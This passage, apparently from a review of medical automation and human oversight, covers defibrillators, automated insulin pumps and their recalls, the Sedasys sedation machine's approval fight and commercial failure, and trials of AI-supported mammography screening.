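The number of survivors doubled (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77 times as many). The researchers compared the number of survivors instead of survival rates because they expected volunteers with an AED to report more arrests, which would have distorted the rates. Nobody received an inappropriate shock. The recorded harms were mostly temporary distress among volunteers and stolen AEDs.

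The trial compared using an unreviewed machine with waiting for an ambulance, which was the realistic alternative. Its volunteers had training, refresher sessions and a response plan, so it did not test what happens when an untrained passer-by takes an AED off a wall. The devices also did little for people in apartment buildings, where volunteers probably took longer to learn of a collapse and reach the person. About four-fifths of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home, so Hallstrom and colleagues expected only a moderate overall benefit. If public AEDs doubled survival wherever they were available, they would save 2,000 to 4,000 more lives a year in the United States.

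Lawmakers had already begun encouraging lay use. The Cardiac Arrest Survival Act, which became law on 13 November 2000 according to MD+DI's *Matters of the Heart*, required federal guidelines on AEDs. It also protects people from civil liability if they use an AED on someone who appears to need it, unless they are grossly negligent or are health professionals acting within their licence. A few years earlier, a draft bill in the Alaska Legislature had listed conditions: the user needed training, the owner had to maintain the device and tell the local ambulance service where it was, and a physician had to approve the purchase rather than each shock.

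### Shocks from inside the chest

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) works without even a bystander. Levi Watkins implanted the first in a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital on 4 February 1980, according to Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. It could recognise and treat only VF, and doctors could not adjust its settings. Modern ICDs also check how suddenly a fast rhythm began, how steady it is, what shape its signal has, and whether the heart's upper and lower chambers are beating independently. Many deliver a burst of painless pacing before a shock. In three trials of patients who had already had a dangerous rhythm, the combined results showed 28% fewer deaths with ICDs than with drugs.

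ICDs sometimes shock people who do not need it, most often because a fast rhythm from the upper chambers resembles a dangerous one. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an early trial in which 13% of patients had an inappropriate shock within two years. Later figures vary widely with the device and the patient. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 Danish patients for a median of 4.3 years and found that 12.1% had an appropriate shock and 2.7% an inappropriate one. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026) reports a higher rate for a newer design with its lead outside the heart and veins, with 7.1% of patients having an inappropriate shock in the first year.

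An unnecessary shock causes serious psychological harm, and Leong and colleagues note that some patients refuse an ICD or have its treatments switched off for fear of one. Older studies linked such shocks to a 1.5- to 2-fold rise in deaths. A later analysis of five trials found no independent link, which suggests that heart disease explained much of the earlier difference.

One remedy was to make the device wait longer before treating. Many dangerous rhythms end without treatment, and three randomised trials found that a longer detection period reduced unnecessary therapy. Pooled results showed fewer deaths and no increase in fainting. A short delay therefore helped some patients, but software could time it and end it. ICDs can also fail to deliver necessary therapy. An autopsy study attributed 6.4% of the sudden deaths among ICD patients to failure to treat VF.

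### Closing the insulin loop

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. Each new reading reflects the effect of earlier doses and feeds into the next calculation. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that may lead to seizures, unconsciousness or death, while too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Before automation, the patient or a parent, rather than a clinician, usually had to watch for these dangers.

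Developers automated insulin dosing in steps. The first glucose sensors sounded an alarm and left the response to a user who might be asleep. In 2013 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, which could stop insulin by itself when glucose fell too low. It could not add insulin automatically, so a false reading could not cause an overdose. In 2016 the agency approved the MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system. It raised and lowered the background supply of insulin, but users still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it, so a system that waits for the sensor to show a rise responds late. With the iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, users enter only whether a meal is larger than usual, smaller or about the same size.

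By October 2026, automated delivery was becoming the standard approach for people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin, and Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, counted three systems cleared for them. The FDA cleared a fourth, twiist, that month. Bellini also describes twiist's pivotal trial, in which 307 adults used the system for 13 weeks. The share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 57% to 73%. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, fell by 0.7 percentage points, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. These are changes from the start of the trial, and taking part may itself have encouraged people to manage their diabetes better.

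A smaller trial measured how much announcing meals to the device still improved glucose control. Twenty-four adults with type 1 diabetes used the MiniMed Vivera algorithm for three consecutive three-week periods. Their glucose was in range 82.3% of the time when they announced every meal, 76.7% when they announced meals as they pleased, and 73.8% when they announced none. Announcing no meals rather than all of them therefore reduced time in range by about two hours a day, though time at dangerously low glucose stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout. The participants already controlled their diabetes unusually well, so the reduction may be larger for others.

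Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that current systems still rely on people to announce meals and exercise. A consensus framework published that October reserves the term "fully closed loop" for systems that work without these announcements. To reach the lowest of its three classes, a system must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time and below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Trials must also show less distress and better quality of life among participants who start with poor scores, since a system could meet the glucose targets and still exhaust its users.

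### When the pump stops and waits

In November 2026 Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blocked insulin tube. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. Stopping until a person responds can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, because the user depends on a steady supply of insulin.

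Other faults have given users no reason to respond. Some of Insulet's Omnipod 5 pods could leak and deliver too little insulin without triggering an alarm, and the FDA told people not to rely on alarms alone. Insulet reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths. The system limits how much insulin it delivers automatically and alerts the user when glucose stays high despite maximum delivery. According to a recall text on beudamed, this alert responds to the high glucose and does not detect the leak.

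Software can also give insulin that the patient doesn't need. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Tandem's Control-IQ+ pumps that could trigger an unexpected correction dose and cause hypoglycaemia. Some phones have failed to deliver alerts that their owners thought were on. AONL (2025), an organisation of nurse leaders, relayed an FDA warning that such failures may have contributed to severe harm and death. A person on the loop can step in only if the alert arrives, a problem Bainbridge raised long ago by asking who notices when the alarm breaks.

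Recalls are better evidence that somebody is still collecting reports of device failures than of how often devices injure people. The notices rarely state how many people used the device or how they would have fared without it.

### Supervision after the action

Humans still supervised these devices in other ways after they stopped approving each shock or dose. The AEDs in the 2004 trial recorded the heart signal and surrounding sound, and a committee reviewed every presumed cardiac arrest without knowing which group it came from. Danish clinicians and technicians enter ICD data into a national registry at clinic visits and when devices transmit remotely. Frodi and colleagues found that, of 26 patients whose first inappropriate shock came after the start of 2017, 15 had their device reprogrammed. The paediatric study *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026) found that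 inappropriate shocks affected 22% of its patients overall, but fell rapidly after doctors reprogrammed devices to require a higher heart rate and a longer detection period before treatment.

This kind of supervision works well when results appear quickly. A heart trace shows within seconds whether a shock has stopped VF, and a glucose sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too large. But if a machine wrongly clears a Pap smear, the woman might not learn of the mistake for years. AEDs and insulin systems also have narrow tasks. An AED makes one decision from one signal, and an insulin system controls one drug.

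Limits on what the device can do contain some of the remaining errors, but clinicians can loosen them. Bellini reports that clinicians familiar with twiist raise its maximum background rate so that it corrects high glucose quickly, even in users who rarely request a mealtime dose. The higher limit makes up for the user's inattention, but it also allows the algorithm to make larger dosing errors.

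The case for letting a device act without approval is strongest where no reviewer could respond in time. It is much weaker for tasks that can usually wait a few hours, such as the prescription renewals that Utah has begun to hand to an AI system. The need for a fast response has not always removed the requirement for a specialist. Sedasys, a machine that adjusted a patient's sedation during a procedure, could be used only when a specialist was available.

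## Sedasys: a sedation machine that kept its specialist backup

Doctors usually sedate patients for a routine endoscopy, in which a camera goes into the bowel (colonoscopy) or down the throat to the stomach (upper endoscopy). In the United States, a nurse could give midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthesia professional could give propofol. Propofol wears off faster, but too much can put the patient under general anaesthesia and stop their breathing, and it has no antidote. Under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery built Sedasys so that the gastroenterologist's own team could give propofol.

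### A machine that could only lower the dose

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, and the patient had to respond by pressing a button. The software used these responses to limit how far clinicians could raise the rate.

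Falling oxygen or slow breathing triggered a stronger reaction. When blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it by hand. It also increased the patient's oxygen supply.

Sedasys never raised the dose by itself, just as the first insulin pumps that could stop insulin automatically could not add any. Clinicians could raise it, and a button let them give an extra dose when the patient was uncomfortable. The button worked even if the patient had low oxygen, had stopped breathing or was not responding. The only firm limit was a 90-second wait between extra doses. Clinicians used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial.

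### The trial

Ethicon first tested the machine on 96 patients with an anaesthesiologist attending every procedure. Anaesthesiologists operated it for half the patients and gastroenterology teams for the rest. The results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthesiologist present.

That trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, the nurses who gave the drugs had no training in general anaesthesia. The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%.

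| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: usual drugs | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
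| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

The improvement in the oxygen score was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Pauses in breathing were about as common with Sedasys as without it, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra oxygen rather than better dosing.

Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients and 5 of the 504 others. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but the dispute over approval came to centre on these episodes.

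### Refusal and approval

On 28 May 2009 the FDA's advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval of Sedasys with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the panel of its concerns, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The FDA refused approval in February 2010, and the society supported the decision.

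Ethicon appealed. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of the planned hearing, sets out both sides' arguments. Five Sedasys patients had slipped into general anaesthesia, compared with one in the other group. The FDA's device centre called the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and wanted to restrict the machine to people trained in general anaesthesia, which would have defeated its purpose. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of these patients had stopped breathing or had low oxygen. It also offered to train users, but the device centre objected that no study had tested whether the training improved outcomes.

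The FDA's device centre and Ethicon also disagreed about the comparison group. The centre wanted a trial against propofol given without the machine by people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon said midazolam and opioids were the right comparison because Sedasys would replace them. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review, the company complained that the FDA had never suggested an anaesthesiologist control group before the refusal. Ethicon's trial showed how the machine compared with what gastroenterology teams already did, but it could not show whether the machine made up for their lack of anaesthesia training.

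The hearing never took place. FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports that Ethicon dropped its appeal when the agency agreed to look at the application again. The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, with these conditions:

- Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild disease (classes I and II on the anaesthesiologists' scale), and who were having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy under minimal to moderate sedation.
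- The person managing the sedation could take no part in the procedure itself.
- That person needed training in propofol's effects, in recognising sedation that was becoming too deep, and in managing a blocked airway. An outside society of anaesthetic pharmacologists developed a course with online teaching and five simulated scenarios.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency. The agency expected Ethicon to write this into its contract with every facility.

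The anaesthesia professional did not have to approve doses or watch the patient. A trained team member supervised the machine and could intervene, and the specialist was there for rescue. Even so, the FDA required more specialist cover for routine use than it had required in the procedure room during the main trial.

### The test for removing the specialist

The FDA set out how Ethicon could get the backup requirement removed, which made this a form of staged autonomy. One study would record how users responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the requirement in place. A second study would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient by hand. Two rescues would mean failing the test, as would one caused by a flaw in the training.

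The second study was meant to show with 99% confidence that patients needed rescue no more than once in 1,000 cases. If *r* is the true rate, the expected number of rescues is *λ* = 7,430*r*, and the chance of seeing no more than one is approximately

*e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*)

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. At a rate of one in 1,000, *λ* is 7.43 and the chance of passing is at most 0.5%, so an unsafe machine would almost certainly have failed. But a much safer one could easily have failed too. At one rescue in 5,000 cases, *λ* is about 1.5 and the study would have recorded two or more rescues about 44% of the time.

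Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the Sedasys business, and the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both post-approval studies as terminated, so it is not known how the machine would have performed. The alarm study had enrolled 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

### Why Sedasys failed

The immediate problem was poor sales. *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), published by AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, cites an insider who told the Wall Street Journal that interest in the machine never met expectations. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business, which may explain the timing. But neither explains why so few hospitals wanted a machine that doctors in the trial had liked.

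The best-supported explanation is the way American insurers pay for sedation. Carl Noback, medical director of a company that provides anaesthesia services, told AORN that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, while an anaesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000. The professional charged a separate fee, but the facility usually had to cover sedation equipment and drugs from a single bundled payment for the procedure. By Noback's figures, replacing the professional with Sedasys would save $400 to $1,850 per case overall, but the facility would pay $150 to $200 more. The facility might also have to spend up to $200,000 on the machine.

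Loma Linda University Medical Center in California at first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, said the hospital then restricted it to patients who were hard to sedate by the usual method, because it made each case more expensive and took longer to set up. Volk thought other hospitals might adopt it if Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, separated the anaesthesia payment from the procedure payment. Andrew Ross of Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, which had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, said the company had described its decision as "driven purely by economics".

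The FDA's conditions reduced the market further. A hospital with operating theatres probably had anaesthesia staff already on site, but a free-standing endoscopy clinic might have had to pay somebody to stand by, which would have removed much of the saving. All four facilities in the initial rollout were hospitals or medical centres, although Ethicon might have started with hospitals anyway. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a hospital group, told AORN that some endoscopy centres wanted the machine to replace an anaesthesia provider, which the label did not allow. He also suspected that facilities feared lawsuits. Noback blamed the limits on which patients were eligible, since many people who need a colonoscopy are in class III, meaning they have more serious disease.

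Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the sedation itself, saying that the machine could lower the dose but not raise it, worked too slowly for busy endoscopy units, and left patients and staff dissatisfied because the FDA allowed only moderate sedation. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned that endoscopy often requires deep sedation. *Robotic Anesthesia*, written soon after the approval, adds that the machine could not prepare for the more uncomfortable parts of a procedure.

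Doctors in the trial gave Sedasys high satisfaction scores, but they were comparing it with midazolam. Doctors used to having an anaesthesiologist give propofol might well have found Sedasys's sedation too light. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Loma Linda's account of costs.

Anaesthesiologists opposed the machine. *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that after the approval their society set up a committee to review the restrictions and planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision and training. It is harder to show that this opposition caused the product to fail. The advisory panel had voted for approval after hearing the society's objections. The FDA's reasons for initially refusing approval overlapped with those objections, but the agency also had the trial data and propofol's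 existing label to consider. If the profession affected sales, it was probably mainly by strengthening the case for the backup requirement.

The profession was also divided. KevinMD (2013) notes that Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anaesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided the machine's development. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the society's review committee, told AORN that the withdrawal was disappointing.

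Safety is a less likely explanation, and Ethicon denied that it played a part. But ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious category, in May 2015. The FDA did not close it until May 2016, after Ethicon had announced its exit.

### Patients or a profession?

Patients arguably needed the backup because the machine could stop the propofol and supply more oxygen, but could not open a blocked airway or breathe for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* also describes this limitation. The main trial was also too small to rule out rare disasters. None of the 496 Sedasys patients died or went to hospital, but the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as about one in 165. Colonoscopy is a routine procedure, often for people with no symptoms, so even one death in several thousand would be serious.

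Supporters of Sedasys could point out that the machine did better on the trial's main safety measure than the sedation gastroenterology teams were already giving, yet the FDA still imposed the specialist requirement on it. Patients whom these teams sedated with midazolam and an opioid had more trouble with low oxygen, and one needed a mask and bag to help with breathing. Anaesthesia professionals also had an income to protect. Talmage Egan, an anaesthesiologist who supported the machine, lists payment and workforce issues among the elements of the wider dispute over propofol. Egan had a financial interest on the other side. *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* discloses his consulting fees from Ethicon and his shares in Scott Laboratories, a company connected with the device.

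This comparison weakens the case for the backup but does not refute it. Unlike midazolam, propofol has no antidote, so a patient who receives too much depends more on somebody with airway skills. The FDA had also specified what evidence would end the requirement, which is hard to explain if its aim was to protect anaesthesiologists' jobs. The requirement probably protected both patients and the profession, but there is no good estimate of how many patients it would have saved because the studies were not finished. The payment rules are harder to defend on safety grounds, since they rewarded using an anaesthesia professional whether or not the patient needed one, and would have continued to do so even if the FDA had dropped its requirement.

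### Automated sedation since 2016

The FDA now lists the Sedasys approval under Scott Laboratories. Other forms of automation have continued elsewhere. In target-controlled infusion, a clinician chooses a drug concentration and a pump uses a mathematical model of the body to reach it. Mahmoud and Mason described this in 2018 as routine in many countries, but not in the United States. Some systems also adjust the target themselves. *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* describes a Chinese system for endoscopy that measures the patient's brain activity every five seconds, raising or lowering the propofol dose to keep a measure of sedation depth near a set level.

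Some hospitals have let other staff give propofol under arrangements that anaesthesiologists design or supervise. In Calgary, Tsai, Reti and colleagues (2026) tested nurse-led, semi-automated sedation in 83 patients whose earlier endoscopies had been incomplete under lighter sedation, using a protocol that the lead anaesthetist helped develop (*Nurse-led target-controlled infusion of propofol for endoscopy*). *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* covers 454 procedures at a hospital where gastroenterologists could give propofol after a lecture from an anaesthesiologist and a test. The chief of anaesthesiology approved and oversaw the programme. An Italian group, Bonura, Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues (2026), reported on eight years of the practice in patients who would have been too ill to be eligible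 for Sedasys (*Non-anesthesiologist-administered propofol sedation for gastrointestinal endoscopy in ASA III patients*).

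## Mammography: from computer prompts to fewer human readings

Screening programmes offer mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, to women without symptoms. Radiologists read the images, and the clinic calls women back for more tests if their images look suspicious. American payment rules contributed to the failure of Sedasys, but a decade earlier they had helped mammography software spread across the country despite little evidence that it worked.

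### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs follow-up. The FDA approved CAD in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how it spread. In 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Medicare later paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

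Early studies supporting CAD mostly tested whether it could mark known cancers on selected mammograms. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a study of CAD in ordinary practice, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie covered in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The team collected 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that they read without it.

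| | Fenton's team: before CAD | Fenton's team: after CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | Lehman and colleagues: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given a normal result) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither study found that CAD helped radiologists detect more cancers overall. In Fenton's study, false alarms rose and biopsies increased by about a fifth. Sensitivity also rose, but this could have been due to chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Assuming the rise was real, the team estimated that clinics would recall 157 more women and biopsy 15 more for each extra cancer found.

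Lehman and colleagues found no increase in false alarms with CAD, but among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). They urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup, and radiologists might have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the main results, so inexperience probably does not explain them.

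AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which CAD did help single readers find more cancers, with only a small increase in recalls. But in 2015, after the larger study appeared, Fenton wrote a commentary, adapted as The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, calling for Medicare to stop covering CAD.

### How prompts can make reading worse

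CAD was supposed to supplement the radiologist's own reading without weakening it. One problem was the number of marks it produced. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Dismissing a mark would therefore almost always be correct, and radiologists who took the marks seriously would recall many healthy women.

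*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* measured this effect in 19 radiologists. They read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal, including 31 from women who later turned out to have cancer. CAD marked 82% of the cancer-free cases. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. All 19 recalled more women when they could see the marks.

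The absence of a mark can also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had not marked them, which is an omission error. In several clinical studies, radiologists had to record their own opinion before seeing the marks. Radiologists lose that protection if they look at the marks early or rely on them to catch what a quick reading misses. They still read every image and make every decision, so checking compliance with a rule requiring human review would not reveal the change.

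### Double reading

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone. Two readers were standard in at least 12 European countries, according to *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a 2008 British trial report. In several studies, a second reader raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes double reading in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the clinic recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains. The second reader identifies more suspected cancers, and the discussion removes some of the false alarms. Double reading takes a lot of specialist time, mostly spent on normal images, and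 many programmes are short of radiologists.

AI could reduce that work in three ways, which leave different amounts of human reading:

- **AI replaces the second reader.** One radiologist reads every scan, and the software does the other reading. Eisemann and colleagues cite a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which this pairing found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.
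- **AI decides how much human attention a scan gets.** It may send low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, or label some scans as normal before people read them. At least one person still reads each scan.
- **AI clears normal scans alone.** No radiologist sees them, just as no cytotechnologist saw the slides that AutoPap cleared. For these scans the software is an autonomous device, like those that already read photographs of the retina.

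### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Lund University, the AI software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious findings on the image.

According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses found that AI reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. Reading an examination once instead of twice halves its workload, so a 44% reduction means that about 88% of the women had a single human reader.

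Eisemann and colleagues report that recalls rose slightly in the first published analysis, from 2.0% to 2.2% of women. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results, with data on cancers that screening had missed, in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
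|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why interval cancers are the test of safety

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some grew too late to be visible on the mammogram, and readers missed others. Interval cancers are common even with two readers. In a Dutch region where two radiologists read every scan, screening detected cancer in 979 women over 12 years, and another 413 had an interval cancer, according to *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer*.

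If a screening programme removes a reader, it cannot immediately count the cancers that reader would have found, because the women who have them receive normal results. The detection rate includes only cancers found at screening, so the harm from fewer readings appears later, as a rise in interval cancers.

A higher detection rate can also be misleading because of overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. MASAI's published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a gain of 76. Interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Sensitivity combines both numbers:

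sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%. Most of the improvement from 74% to 81% therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier may have helped. Others may have been overdiagnosed.

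MASAI's main test was whether the interval-cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met this criterion. ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). The trial provides good evidence that removing the second radiologist for most women did not cause a large increase in missed cancers. An 18% increase, the worst case within the confidence interval, would mean about one more interval cancer per 3,200 women.

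Interval cancers have drawbacks as a measure. They are rare, with only about 175 among more than 100,000 women, and researchers had to wait two years to count them. Rates from different programmes are also hard to compare. Lehman and colleagues found 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are less than half those in MASAI, but Lehman and colleagues followed women for at most 12 months, which gave missed cancers less time to appear.

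### PRAIM: two readers, less time

Germany's PRAIM study took place within ordinary screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, as the country's binding guideline still required. They could choose, case by case, whether to use a program called Vara MG. It labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be normal, the program's "safety net" displayed an alert with a prompt to reconsider.

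In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, at least one radiologist used the program to read the scans of 260,739 women, and neither radiologist used it for another 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

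The adjustment matters a lot because some radiologists read the scans labelled normal in Vara's program, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the comparison group. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. MASAI is stronger evidence because it was randomised, but PRAIM better shows how radiologists use such software when they can choose whether to use it.

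Unlike CAD, the safety net displayed an alert for only 0.9% of the women in the AI group, and only after the radiologist had formed an opinion. The 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, and at the time of the study it was not yet known how many of the women concerned had cancer.

The "normal" label may have weakened review, even though the rules still required two readers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. The label may not be the cause, because easy scans probably take less time anyway and the researchers had no reading times from the comparison group. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software classified as normal. They found 25 among the 107,164 such examinations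 in the comparison group, where they submitted their reports without AI. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Automation bias might explain the gap, but so might chance or the radiologists' choice of cases. Even if the label caused them to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more.

PRAIM also gives a rough estimate of what radiologists add by reading scans that AI labels normal. In the AI group, these readings led clinics to recall 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. By the earlier calculation, the readings are worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as harmful as a false recall, before counting the radiologists' time. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, reading each of these scans twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found.

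Eisemann and colleagues then used the existing results to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the software labelled normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. The calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it omits any that both they and the software missed. The researchers planned to look for interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

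### Britain's EDITH trial

Britain is testing two of the three changes against ordinary double reading. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), the registry entry for a trial called EDITH, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

- Two human experts read each scan, as they do now.
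- One expert reads the scan, and AI then acts as the second reader.
- AI reads first. One expert reads the scan if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two read it if the likelihood is high. A very high score always sends the scan to arbitration, in which another expert or a panel decides.

When AI reads second, the radiologist forms an opinion before the software can influence it, but when AI reads first, the radiologists know its result. Laboratory experiments have measured how much this knowledge sways radiologists by showing them deliberately wrong AI scores. EDITH tests both orders in the same screening programme, so it may show whether the order matters in practice.

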